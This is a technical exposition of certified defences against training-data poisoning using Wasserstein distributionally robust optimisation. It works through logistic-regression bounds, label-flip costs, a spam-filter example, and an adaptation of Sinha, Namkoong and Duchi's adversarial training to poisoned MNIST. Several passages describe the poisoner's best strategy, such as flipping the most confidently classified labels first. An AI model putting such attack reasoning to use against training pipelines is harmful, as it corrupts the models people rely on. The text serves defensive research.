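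To approach the worst case, the opponent takes a tiny share t of one training example and moves it a distance ρn/t in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The average distance moved over the whole dataset is still ρ. As t shrinks, the moved share travels further out, where the slope of a convex loss approaches its maximum, and the average loss approaches the value given by the formula above.

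No real clean dataset looks like that, and if the features have a fixed range, the opponent cannot make such a move. The penalty is then only an upper bound on the worst case. For piecewise-linear losses, such as the hinge and absolute losses, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a finite convex program that accounts for the range and computes the worst case exactly. The program does not cover the logistic loss, which is curved.

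Absolute error doesn't need such extreme moves. The opponent can shift every example by ρ in the direction that increases its error, which raises the average loss by the full penalty. A ball of radius ρ allows this shift for every Wasserstein exponent, so the penalty is the same for all of them. The shift is a counterexample to the argument in *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) that an exponent above 1 would reduce the problem to a single distribution. Because the penalty doesn't depend on the exponent, the best exponent is the one that needs the smallest radius, which is 1 for an attacker who replaces a small fraction of the data.

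### Charging for a changed label

Ordinary norm regularization corresponds to setting κ, the transport distance added for changing a label, to infinity. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call this counterintuitive because it treats every recorded label as correct. This is a serious gap in a defence against poisoning, because the regularized loss gives no certificate against label flips that change the class counts.

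A finite κ closes the gap. In regression with absolute error, let the distance between two examples be the distance between their inputs plus κ times the difference between their labels. The penalty becomes

$$\rho\,\max\big(\|\theta\|_*,\ 1/\kappa\big)$$

because one unit of budget can change the score by ‖θ‖\* or the label by 1/κ, and the opponent picks the larger. Shrinking the weights lowers the penalty only until ‖θ‖\* reaches 1/κ. Below that, label changes determine the bound, and regularization cannot reduce it further.

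For classification, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, derived an exact program. Labels are +1 or −1, and the margin mᵢ = yᵢ(θ·xᵢ) is positive when the model classifies example i correctly. The program is

$$\min_{\theta,\lambda,s}\ \ \lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{cases}\log(1+e^{-m_i})\le s_i\\ \log(1+e^{m_i})-\kappa\lambda\le s_i\\ \|\theta\|_*\le\lambda\end{cases}$$

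Here λ is the penalty per unit of transport. The first constraint makes sᵢ at least the loss with the recorded label. The second makes it at least the loss with the opposite label, minus the penalty κλ for the flip. The third makes λ large enough that moving an input never raises the loss by more than the penalty for moving it. The program is convex, so standard solvers find its optimum.

Flipping a label raises the logistic loss by exactly the margin, since log(1 + eᵐ) − log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) = m. For a fixed model, the worst-case loss is therefore

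$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log(1+e^{-m_i})+\min_{\lambda\ge\|\theta\|_*}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\ m_i-\kappa\lambda)\Big\}$$

The opponent gains ‖θ‖\* per unit of budget by moving inputs and mᵢ/κ by flipping the label of example i. It therefore does best to flip the labels of the examples with the largest margins first, as long as mᵢ/κ is above ‖θ‖\*, and to use the rest of the budget to move inputs. This means the certificate depends most on the labels of the examples the model classifies most confidently. As κ tends to infinity, the gain from flipping labels vanishes and only the norm penalty remains.

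*A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019) interprets κ as the reliability of the labels and develops a specialized solver for the program. In the 2015 experiments, a general-purpose solver took 9.2 seconds on 1,000 examples, while ordinary regularized logistic regression took 4.2 seconds. Setting κ = 1 instead of infinity raised test accuracy by 0.3 to 1 percentage points on three small medical and radar datasets and three pairs of handwritten digits. These experiments used unpoisoned training data, so the gains reflect resistance to overfitting and ordinary label noise.

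### A logistic example with numbers

Suppose a spam filter is trained on 10,000 emails, and an attacker has tampered with at most 2% of them. The trainer scales each email's feature vector to have Euclidean length at most 1, so any two vectors are at most 2 apart. The trained weight vector has length 3, and the margins on the poisoned training set are as follows.

| Share of emails | Margin | Logistic loss |
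|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 0.127 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.313 |
| 10% | −1 | 1.313 |

The average training loss is 0.301. If the attacker could change inputs but not labels, the radius is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 and the penalty is 0.04 × 3 = 0.12. The model's average loss on the clean training emails is then at most 0.301 + 0.12 = 0.421.

If the attacker can also change labels, two examples are at most 2 + κ apart, so the radius is 0.02 × (2 + κ). Each unit of budget can then raise the loss by 3 if the attacker moves inputs, or by 2/κ if it flips the labels of emails with margin 2, and the worst case is the larger of the two. Every row of the next table has enough of these emails to use up the whole budget.

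| What the attacker could change in 2% of emails | κ | Radius ρ | Added to the loss | Bound on clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | infinite | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Labels only | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Labels only | 10 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Inputs and labels | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Inputs and labels | 2/3 | 0.053 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Inputs and labels | 10 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.02 |

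The bound for label flips with κ = 0.5 is the best possible, since restoring the true labels of 2% of the emails could raise the loss by 2 on each. With κ = 10, the same attack requires a radius of 0.2, and the opponent can do far more damage by using that radius to change inputs. The trainer may try many values of κ after seeing the data and keep the lowest bound, because the limit on the attack guarantees that the clean training set is inside the ball for every κ if the trainer adjusts the radius to match.

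A bound above log 2 ≈ 0.69 is useless here, because a model whose weights are all zero gives both labels a probability of one half and so has that loss on any dataset, poisoned or not. Robust training can always choose this model, so its certificate never exceeds 0.69. With fixed labels, it chooses zero weights once ρ reaches half the length of the average of yᵢxᵢ. That length is at most 1 in this example, so a radius of 0.5, or a poisoned fraction of 25%, is always enough to make the filter useless. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues saw the same result in a simulation with ten features and κ = 1, where the weights were close to zero for any radius of 0.1 or more.

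A bound on the loss also gives only a loose bound on the error rate. Each misclassified email has a loss of at least 0.69, so a loss bound of 0.42 shows only that the error rate is at most 61%. The 2015 paper gives a separate linear program for the worst-case error rate, which produces a tighter bound. In the case where only inputs change, 10% of the emails are already misclassified, and an email with margin 1 is 1/3 from the decision boundary. A budget of 0.04 is enough to move another 12% across it, for a worst-case error rate of 22%.

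For an attacker who replaces 2% of the emails, however, counting the replaced emails gives a tighter bound than all of these except the one for label flips alone. No email that fits the format can have a loss above log(1 + e³) ≈ 3.05, so 2% of them can add at most 0.061 to the average loss. The clean loss is therefore at most 0.36 and the clean error rate at most 12%, whether or not labels have changed. The Wasserstein bound is useful when the attacker makes small changes to many examples. If every input may have moved by up to 0.04, the radius is again 0.04 and the bound is still 0.42, while counting gives a bound of 3.05.

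These figures apply only to the clean training emails. To cover new emails, the trainer must add a sampling term to the radius, and each 0.01 added to the radius raises the bound by 0.03 when labels are fixed. The term may be small for such simple models. In another of the 2015 simulations, with ten features and clean data, the worst-case loss exceeded the test loss in 95% of trials at a radius of about 0.2 for 10 training examples, 0.02 for 100 and 0.003 for 1,000. Finding those radii required a large test sample from the true distribution.

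### Why squared loss fails

Squared error, the usual loss for linear regression, has no finite worst case over a W₁ ball on unbounded data, just like the quadratic loss in the previous section. According to *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls* (2020), the worst-case loss over a W_p ball is finite if and only if the loss grows no faster than the p-th power of the distance.

If labels can change, the worst-case squared error over a W₁ ball of any positive radius is infinite for every model. If labels are fixed, it is infinite for every model except the one with zero weights, whose predictions do not depend on the input. Robust training would then choose zero weights, however small the radius.

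The trainer can switch to the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors but grows only linearly beyond its threshold. The trainer can also clip the data, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite. That constant is proportional to the largest possible error in the permitted region, so the penalty can be large even if every training error is small.

Squared error also has a finite worst case over a W₂ ball. A general bound in Kuhn and colleagues' survey, applied to squared error, gives

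$$\sup_{G:\ W_2(G,\hat D_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_G\big[(\theta\cdot x-y)^2\big]\ \le\ \Big(\sqrt{\text{MSE}}+\rho\,\|(\theta,-1)\|_*\Big)^2$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on the training data and one norm measures the movement of input and label together. The −1 is there because the error changes when the label moves. The drawback is that replacing a fraction β of the data requires a W₂ radius of √β·Δ instead of βΔ, where Δ is the furthest any example can move. With β = 1%, Δ = 1, an MSE of 0.25 and a dual norm of 1.5, the bound is (0.5 + 0.15)² ≈ 0.42. For absolute error, the same attack adds only 0.015 to the training loss.

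### Farokhi's penalties and experiments

Farokhi applies the Lipschitz bound to regression and classification, but the formulas for absolute error need correcting. He derives a Lipschitz constant of ‖θ‖ but writes the penalty in the training objective as ‖θ‖². The constant is also too small. His distance includes changes to labels as well as inputs, so with Euclidean distance the constant should be √(‖θ‖² + 1), which agrees with the theorem of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues.

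| Length of θ | Printed penalty | Derived penalty | Correct penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25ρ | 0.5ρ | 1.12ρ |
| 1 | ρ | ρ | 1.41ρ |
| 2 | 4ρ | 2ρ | 2.24ρ |

On unbounded data the correct penalty is exact, so a smaller penalty does not give a certificate. The printed penalty is large enough only when the norm of θ exceeds about 1.27.

The error matters less for training. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that a squared Euclidean norm penalty does not come from a Wasserstein ball, but yields the same classifiers as the plain norm if the trainer adjusts the penalty's strength. The same holds for regression with a convex loss. If a nonzero θ is optimal with penalty ρ‖θ‖, it is also optimal with penalty c‖θ‖² for c = ρ/(2‖θ‖). A trainer can therefore use the squared penalty that most software offers and compute the certificate afterwards with the correct formula.

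Besides Wine Quality, the red-wine data described earlier, Farokhi's experiments use two other public datasets. In Boston Housing, the model predicts house prices from neighbourhood features. In Adult, a classification task, the model predicts from census records whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Farokhi poisoned the training data at random and compared training with and without the regularizer. The regularized models performed better under heavy poisoning. Without poisoning they performed somewhat worse, as one would expect, because the penalty guards against an attack that did not happen.

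The experiments support the claim in the paper's title, that regularization helps, more than they support the certificate. Farokhi does not compare the bound with the test loss, so the results do not show whether the bound is close to the actual loss or many times larger. The attacks are also random and not adapted to the defence. Farokhi leaves neural networks to future work.

*Regularization can help mitigate poisoning attacks... with the right hyperparameters* (2021) tests logistic regression with a squared-norm penalty against a stronger attack, in which the poison is optimized to account for the defender choosing the penalty's strength afterwards. It finds that regularization reduces the damage, and that earlier work, which kept the strength fixed, made the learner look more vulnerable than it is. A later version of this work, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano,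 Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023), reaches the same conclusion about fixed strengths. This agrees with the Wasserstein account, in which the penalty's strength is the radius and has to grow with the attack. But these results are for particular attacks and do not bound the clean loss under others.

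## Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's training procedure and its certificate

Linear models allow a shortcut because an input affects their loss only through a single score. A neural network's loss can rise and fall many times as the input moves, so finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball is generally intractable. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) avoids this problem by fixing a penalty for each unit of transport instead of a total budget. If the penalty is high enough and the network is smooth, the objective maximized to find each worst-case example has only one peak, which ordinary gradient methods can find.

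Sinha and colleagues presented this work in a talk at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They designed the method to defend against adversarial examples, inputs that someone alters slightly after training to make the model err. Their theorems assume clean training examples and certify against a shift in the data after training, and none of their experiments involves poisoning. But re-centring the certificate on poisoned data takes a few lines of algebra, and their settings for handwritten digits show how large an attack the result could cover.

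### A price per unit of transport

Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of turning example z₀ into z. Sinha and colleagues mostly use the squared Euclidean distance. They measure how far apart two distributions are by W_c, the least average cost of turning one into the other. With the squared Euclidean distance, W_c is the square of W₂, so a radius of 0.25 in their units is a W₂ radius of 0.5.

For a price γ per unit of cost, the robust surrogate of an example z₀ is

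$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

The surrogate is the largest value, over all perturbed versions of the example, of the loss minus a penalty for the perturbation. Leaving the example unchanged incurs no penalty, so the surrogate is never below the ordinary loss.

The surrogate is useful because of a duality theorem by Blanchet and Murthy, which Sinha and colleagues prove again in a simpler setting. For any centre Q and any radius ρ above zero,

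$$\sup_{G:\ W_c(G,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_G\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big]\ =\ \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)\big]\Big\}$$

The left side requires a search over every distribution in the ball, while the right side requires only a separate search for each example and a choice of one number, γ.

The left side cannot exceed the right. Suppose a transport plan turns Q into G at an average cost of at most ρ. Whenever the plan moves z₀ to z, ℓ(θ; z) is at most φ_γ(θ; z₀) + γc(z, z₀) by the definition of the surrogate. Averaging over the plan shows that the average loss under G is at most γρ plus the average surrogate under Q, for every γ ≥ 0. A certificate needs only this direction. Proving that the best γ gives equality is harder and requires the loss and the cost to be continuous.

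Suppose, for example, that the dataset is a single point at 3 and the model's loss at z is z². With γ = 4, the opponent does best by moving the point to z = 4, where the loss is 16 and the penalty is 4 × 1² = 4. The surrogate is therefore 12, compared with an ordinary loss of 9. For a budget of ρ = 1, the bound is 4 × 1 + 12 = 16, which is exactly the loss at 4, the furthest the opponent can move the point. Both γ = 2 and γ = 10 give a valid but looser bound of 20. If γ is 1 or less, the surrogate is infinite, because the loss minus the penalty grows without limit as the point moves further out.

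Sinha and colleagues fix γ rather than choosing ρ in advance, and train the model to minimize the average surrogate on the training data. This differs slightly from the usual form of adversarial training, which lets every example move up to the same fixed limit. Their method penalizes movement instead, so examples whose loss rises steeply move further than the others.

### Why a high price leaves a single peak

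Computing the surrogate requires a maximization. For a general network, gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum and give a value below the true surrogate, which would invalidate the certificate.

A high price removes the local peaks if the loss is smooth in the input. Let H be the smoothness constant, meaning that the gradient of the loss changes by at most H per unit of movement in the input. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most H in any direction. If the cost c curves upwards at a rate of at least 1, subtracting γc contributes a downward curvature of at least γ. For any two points z and z′, writing f(z) = ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀),

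$$f(z')\ \le\ f(z)+\nabla f(z)\cdot(z'-z)-\frac{\gamma-H}{2}\,\|z'-z\|_2^2$$

When γ is above H, the last term puts f below each of its tangents and makes it strongly concave. f then has a single peak, which gradient ascent approaches at a geometric rate. The squared Euclidean distance has a curvature of 2, so with that distance γ only needs to be above H/2. In the example, the loss z² has H = 2, which is why the surrogate became finite just above γ = 1.

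Strong concavity also makes it possible to correct for stopping the ascent early. If f curves downwards at a rate of at least μ and the ascent stops at ẑ, the inequality above (with μ in place of γ − H) shows that the true maximum is at most

$$f(\hat z)+\frac{\|\nabla f(\hat z)\|_2^2}{2\mu}$$

A trainer who adds the second term has a valid upper bound on the surrogate, even though gradient ascent never reaches the exact peak.

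The argument fails for networks with ReLU activations, whose slope jumps at zero, and finding their worst-case perturbations is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), whose slope changes gradually. The argument also requires that subtracting the cost add downward curvature in every direction, which fails when the cost is the squared largest change in any one pixel. Sinha and colleagues offer a separate algorithm for that cost, but the convergence guarantee does not extend to it.

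### The training loop

At each step, Algorithm 1 draws a training example z₀ and, starting from it, runs gradient ascent on the loss minus a penalty for moving away from z₀. This produces a perturbed example ẑ. The algorithm then updates the model's parameters with an ordinary gradient step, using the loss at ẑ instead of z₀.

The parameter update holds the worst perturbation fixed, even though it depends on the parameters. This is valid because f is flat at its peak, so a small shift in the peak's position has no first-order effect on its height. The gradient of the surrogate with respect to θ is therefore the gradient of the loss at the peak.

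Theorem 2 shows that this procedure converges even when the loss is not convex in the parameters. Write F for the expected surrogate under the distribution from which training examples are drawn. After T steps of a suitable constant size,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\big\|_2^2\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8KF_0}{T}}+\frac{2J^2}{\gamma-H}\,\epsilon,\qquad K=K_0+\frac{J^2}{\gamma-H}$$

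Here σ measures the noise in the gradients, F₀ is how far the objective starts above its minimum, and ε is the error allowed in each inner maximization. K₀ is the smoothness constant in the parameters. J bounds how fast the gradient with respect to the parameters changes as the input moves, and how fast the gradient with respect to the input changes as the parameters move.

The first term falls at the rate 1/√T, as in ordinary training on a smooth non-convex loss. The second term does not shrink with T, so more training steps cannot remove the error left by inexact inner maximizations. Both terms grow without limit as γ falls towards H, so training becomes harder as the trainer asks for more robustness.

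A small gradient shows only that training is near a stationary point, which may not be the best model, but the certificate does not depend on finding the best model.

### What Theorem 3 certifies

Let P be the clean distribution and z₁, …, zₙ a clean sample from it. Theorem 3 assumes that the loss never exceeds M in absolute value. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), it holds for all parameters θ, all radii ρ and all prices γ at once that

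$$\sup_{G:\ W_c(G,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_G\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\epsilon_n(t)$$

The ball on the left is centred on P, the distribution that produced the training data. The bound therefore covers deployment on any distribution within ρ of P.

The last term pays for estimating the average surrogate from a finite sample. It has the form

$$\epsilon_n(t)=b_1\frac{M}{\sqrt n}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(M u)}\;du+b_2M\sqrt{\frac tn}$$

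where b₁ and b₂ are numerical constants. The covering number N(δ) counts how many loss functions one needs so that the loss of every model in the class is within δ of one of them at all inputs. If two losses differ by at most δ everywhere, their surrogates also differ by at most δ, so a cover for the losses is also a cover for the surrogates. Searching over an infinite set of distributions therefore adds nothing to the statistical complexity of the problem.

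The paper prints the factor before the integral as γ√M/√n, which cannot be correct in general. Multiplying the loss and γ by 0.01 makes every other term in the inequality 100 times smaller, but makes this one 1,000 times smaller. The standard covering argument gives the factor M/√n shown here.

For a model with k parameters trained on n examples, the error term is of order √(k/n). MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits used in the experiments, has 60,000 training images, so a network with 60,000 parameters has √(k/n) = 1, before multiplying by the constants and the largest possible loss. Assigning equal probability to all ten digits gives a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.3, so the error term can easily make the certificate useless. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too large for security-critical applications, and point out that most learning theory for deep networks has the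 same problem.

#### The radius at which the bound is tight

After training, the trainer can measure how much robustness a given penalty γ provides. Sinha and colleagues define the achieved robustness, ρ̂ₙ, as the average transport cost of moving the training examples to their worst perturbations. At exactly this radius, γρ̂ₙ plus the average surrogate equals the worst-case loss over the ball around the training data. The opponent attains this loss by moving each example to its worst perturbation, so the certificate is the average loss on the perturbed examples, apart from the sampling error.

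At other radii the bound is looser. For a fixed γ, it is a straight line in ρ, while the true worst-case loss is a concave curve that the line touches at ρ̂ₙ. A small error in the radius therefore loosens the bound only slightly. Far beyond ρ̂ₙ, the line keeps rising even if the loss has a maximum that the curve cannot exceed. The trainer could use a smaller γ there, but only if the inner search remained solvable.

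By Theorem 4, under the smoothness assumptions and on a bounded region, the robustness achieved on the sample is close to its value under P. The error again grows with the number of parameters.

Another version of the certificate does not use covering numbers. For any set of labelled test examples, γρ plus the average surrogate loss on those examples bounds the worst-case expected loss over the Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around their empirical distribution, because the duality result holds whatever distribution the ball is centred on. This bound is deterministic, but it is specific to those examples and does not extend to the distribution they came from. A defender with a clean test set could measure the loss on it directly instead of using the bound.

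### The experiments

Sinha and colleagues began with artificial data in two dimensions, where the decision boundary is easy to draw. Points are classed by whether they lie inside or outside a circle, and the researchers removed those near the circle to leave a wide gap. They trained two very small networks at γ = 2, one with ELU activations and one with ReLU, each with hidden layers of four and two units. About 70% of the points belong to the inner class, so robust training should push the boundary outwards. It did so for both networks, but only the ELU network's boundary was evenly round. The ReLU network remained more sensitive in some directions than in others.

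For MNIST, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi used a network with three convolutional layers and ELU activations. The average Euclidean norm of an image was 9.21, and they set γ to 0.04 times that, or about 0.37. Each inner search took 15 gradient steps. Their simple implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, which is about as long as other adversarial training methods take.

All the models Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi compared reached at least 99% accuracy on unperturbed test images, so training for robustness barely reduced accuracy at this setting. Under attacks by projected gradient ascent, which searches step by step for a damaging perturbation within a fixed distance, their model made fewer errors than the ordinary model and models trained with three other adversarial methods. Their model was also the most stable, because for a given penalty on transport cost, its worst perturbations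 had the lowest average transport cost, which differed by orders of magnitude between training methods.

These results concern small perturbations. When Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi halved γ to 0.02 times the average norm, the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between the methods became less clear. Against large perturbations, particularly those with a limit on the change to each pixel, their model did worse than models trained for such attacks. They describe their method as a heuristic for large perturbations, like the other methods.

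An experiment with a simulated cart and pole illustrates the shift after training that the theorem is meant to cover. Ordinary and robust agents learned to keep the pole upright in episodes of at most 400 steps. In the original simulation, both lasted about 400 steps. With gravity five times as strong, the ordinary agent lasted 190 steps on average and the robust agent 398. With a pole twice as heavy, the ordinary agent averaged 150 steps and the robust agent 334.

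#### How much of the MNIST certificate is proved

Sinha and colleagues plot their certificate for MNIST against the worst-case test loss, and the certificate is higher throughout. But they leave the statistical error, εₙ(t), out of the plot, so the curve is evidence that the formula works well in practice, not a complete certificate for new digits.

A second gap is that gradient ascent may not find the worst perturbation. At the main setting, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so about 1,200 images have no guarantee that it does. The proposed check for concavity is also approximate, because it examines the second derivatives of the loss only at each training image. The loss may curve gently at an image and more sharply farther away, where the ascent could have missed a higher peak.

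A rigorous check would need a bound on H over the whole search region. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, note that such bounds can be computed for small networks but quickly become intractable or too loose to be useful for larger ones. They list MNIST as the largest dataset for the method. *MixTrain* (2018) puts the useful range of perturbations at a Euclidean distance of about 0.1 or less. That is a rough judgement about one form of attack, but replacing a training image involves much larger distances.

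### Putting poisoned data at the centre

The derivation below does not appear in the paper. It combines the definition of the surrogate with the argument about an attacker who has seen the sample.

Let zᵢ be a clean training example and zᵢ′ the example that the attacker left in its place. For most examples the two are the same. The clean example is one of the points that the surrogate of zᵢ′ takes into account, so

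$$\ell(\theta;z_i)\ \le\ \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i')+\gamma\,c(z_i,z_i')$$

Suppose the attacker changed a fraction β of the examples and moved none of them further than Δ, with the squared distance as the cost. Averaging the inequality over the training set gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;z_i)\ \le\ \gamma\beta\Delta^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i')$$

The left side is the average loss on clean examples that the trainer never sees. The trainer can compute the right side, given bounds on β and Δ.

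To reach the clean risk, the trainer must add a generalization term, eₙ. This is an upper bound on the gap between the clean risk and the average loss on the clean sample, for all models in the class at once. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big]\ \le\ \gamma\beta\Delta^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i')+e_n$$

The covering argument that gives εₙ(t) also gives eₙ, which depends on the number of parameters in the same way. As in the earlier argument, the attacker cannot influence this term, and the bound holds even if the attacker saw the clean sample first.

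If the attacker instead fixes a poison distribution in advance, Theorem 3 applies directly, with the poisoned mixture D as the training distribution and P as the shifted one. The transport cost between them is at most βΔ², and the last term of the bound is εₙ(t).

Neither version of the derivation uses smoothness or concavity, but those properties matter when the trainer computes the surrogate. The certificate can therefore fail in two separate ways. If the attack was larger than βΔ², the assumption about the attacker was wrong. If gradient ascent missed a peak, the computed value is not a valid bound, even if that assumption was right.

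### The bound for poisoned digits

An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers between 0 and 1. Two images can therefore be at most √784 = 28 apart, for a squared distance of 784. With γ = 0.368, replacing 1% of the images adds

$$\gamma\beta\Delta^2=0.368\times0.01\times784\approx2.9$$

to the bound. This is above the loss of 2.3 from random guessing, before adding the average surrogate and the generalization term. The certificate is useless against this attack, however well the network has learned the digits. At β = 0.1%, or 60 images, the term falls to 0.29.

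Pairs of genuine digits are much closer together than 28. Pixel values are never negative, so the squared distance between two images is at most the sum of their squared norms. For two images of average norm, that sum is 2 × 9.21² ≈ 170, so they are at most about 13 apart.

| Images replaced | Squared distance Δ² | Attack term, γ = 0.368 | Implied limit on the error rate | Attack term, γ = 0.184 |
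|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 784 | 2.89 | none | 1.44 |
| 0.1% | 784 | 0.29 | 42% | 0.14 |
| 1% | 170 | 0.63 | 90% | 0.31 |
| 0.1% | 170 | 0.06 | 9% | 0.03 |

The error rates in the fourth column are the attack term divided by log 2 ≈ 0.69, the lowest loss a misclassified example can have. Replacing 1% of the images at the realistic distance gives a limit of 90%, the error rate of random guessing. These limits are optimistic because they leave out the other two terms of the bound.

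The defender cannot assume that poisoned images will stay within the realistic distance, because an attacker could submit an almost white image, which is much further from an ordinary digit. To enforce the figure of 170, the trainer would have to reject every image with a norm above 9.21. That is the average norm, so this would discard many genuine digits. A higher limit would keep more of them but raise Δ².

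Lowering γ reduces the attack term, as the last column shows, but it raises the surrogate. It also removes the guarantee that gradient ascent computes the surrogate correctly. At γ = 0.184, this guarantee is missing for more than 10% of the images. A large γ makes the search easy, but it also multiplies the squared distance in the bound, so the method is least suited to attackers who move a few images a long way.

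#### Counting the replaced images

Against such attackers, counting the replaced examples gives a better bound with less work, as it did for the spam filter. Suppose the trainer mixes the network's predicted probabilities with 1% of a uniform guess. Every class then has a probability of at least 0.001, so the loss cannot exceed 6.9. The mixing raises the loss on any example by at most 0.01. Replacing 1% of the images can hide at most 0.01 × 6.9 = 0.069 of average loss, compared with 2.9 or 0.63 in the table. The argument is simpler for the error rate, since restoring 1% of the images can raise the training error by at most one percentage point.

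Counting needs no smooth activations or inner search, and it does not depend on how far the images moved. It needs the same generalization term eₙ as the Wasserstein bound to apply to new digits.

The transport term is smaller than the counting term only if γΔ² is below 6.9, meaning the attacker moves each image by less than about 4.3. Even then, the trainer must include the amount by which the surrogate exceeds the ordinary loss.

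The cap on the loss also limits how far the inner search must look. At more than 4.3 from an image, the penalty for the perturbation exceeds any possible loss, so the maximum must lie within that distance. The trainer needs to establish concavity only there. For any image where that fails, the trainer can use the cap, 6.9, as the surrogate. If 2% of the images need this, as the approximate check suggests, it adds at most 0.14 to the bound.

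### Flipped labels cost infinitely much

All of the figures above are for an attacker who replaces images and leaves the number of examples in each class unchanged. Sinha and colleagues use the cost

$$c\big((x,y),(x_0,y_0)\big)=\|x-x_0\|_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\ne y_0\}$$

where the last part is zero if the labels match and infinite if they differ. This suits adversarial examples, since someone who alters a photograph of a stop sign does not change what the sign is. It also simplifies the search, because the surrogate only has to consider changes to the image.

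For poisoning, it has the same drawback as Li and colleagues' infinite penalty. Any attack that changes the class counts puts the clean data outside every ball of finite radius. If an attacker relabels a single 3 as an 8, or inserts extra images of one digit, γρ is infinite and the certificate gives no bound.

Label flips that leave the number of examples in each class unchanged have a finite transport cost, but it is still large. An attacker might relabel 300 threes as eights and 300 eights as threes, which changes 1% of the MNIST training labels. The transport plan then has to exchange the images, so at a squared distance of 170 the attack term is 0.63, the same as for replacing the images.

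The infinite transport cost of changing a label would also invalidate a certificate that relied on the Wasserstein ball containing the clean distribution P. The proportion of sevens in a finite sample almost never exactly equals their probability under P, and any discrepancy puts P at an infinite distance from the sample. Theorem 3 and the adaptation to poisoned data both avoid this problem because they account for the difference between the sample and P with a generalization term instead of transport.

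If changing a label had a finite transport cost κ, the certificate would cover every label flip. Computing the surrogate would then require a search over images for each possible label, which for MNIST means ten inner searches per example instead of one. Flipping a fraction β of the labels would add only γβκ to the bound.

κ is difficult to choose. A well-trained network gives the wrong labels almost no probability, so with the loss capped at 6.9, the loss on a wrong label is close to 6.9 for nearly every digit. If γκ is half of that, flips of 1% of the labels add only 0.035 to the first term, but changing the label of almost any example now raises its loss by more than the penalty γκ, and the average surrogate rises to about 3.5 or more. To prevent this, γκ has to be close to 6.9. The bound for 1% of flipped labels is then about 0.069 above the average surrogate without label changes. Simply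 counting each flipped label as adding at most 6.9 to the loss gives a bound the same 0.069 above the ordinary training loss.

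## Small changes to many examples and the case for adversarial training

Against an attacker who replaces images or flips labels, counting the affected examples usually gives a better bound than measuring how far they moved. Measuring distance is usually better when the attacker changes every training input slightly and keeps the labels. Of the Wasserstein balls compared earlier, the W∞ ball gives the tightest bound against this attack. An infinite penalty for label changes also does no harm here, because the attacker makes none.

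The natural defence is standard adversarial training. For each training example, the trainer searches for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed distance ε, then updates the model on the perturbed version.

### Why a limit per example is a W∞ ball

Let (xᵢ′, yᵢ) be the poisoned training examples, and suppose that changing a label has infinite cost. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x-x_i'\|\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta;x,y_i)\ =\ \sup_{G:\ W_\infty(G,\hat D_n)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_G\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big]$$

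The left side is the adversarial training loss and the right side is the worst-case loss over a W∞ ball of radius ε. For any distribution G in the ball, some transport plan turns the training data into G without moving any mass further than ε. The loss at any point where the plan sends mass from example i is at most the maximum for that example on the left, so the right side cannot exceed the left. Moving every example to its worst point within ε produces a distribution inside the ball, so the right side cannot be smaller either.

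If the attacker moved no input further than ε, this ball contains the clean sample, so the adversarial training loss is at least the average loss on that sample. As with Sinha and colleagues' method, the computed value is a certificate only if the trainer finds the true worst perturbation.

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proposed adversarial training as a defence against poisoning on these grounds. Their Theorem 1 is about distributions rather than samples. If the perturbed distribution is within W∞ distance ε of the clean one, any classifier's clean risk is at most its adversarial risk on the perturbed distribution. The proof combines the symmetry of the Wasserstein distance with the equality above, which they take from earlier work.

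### Delusive attacks

Tao and colleagues call these attacks "delusive", a term from 2006 research on classical learning systems. Checking the labels does not help, because they are correct. If the attacker has altered every image, discarding the altered ones leaves nothing to train on.

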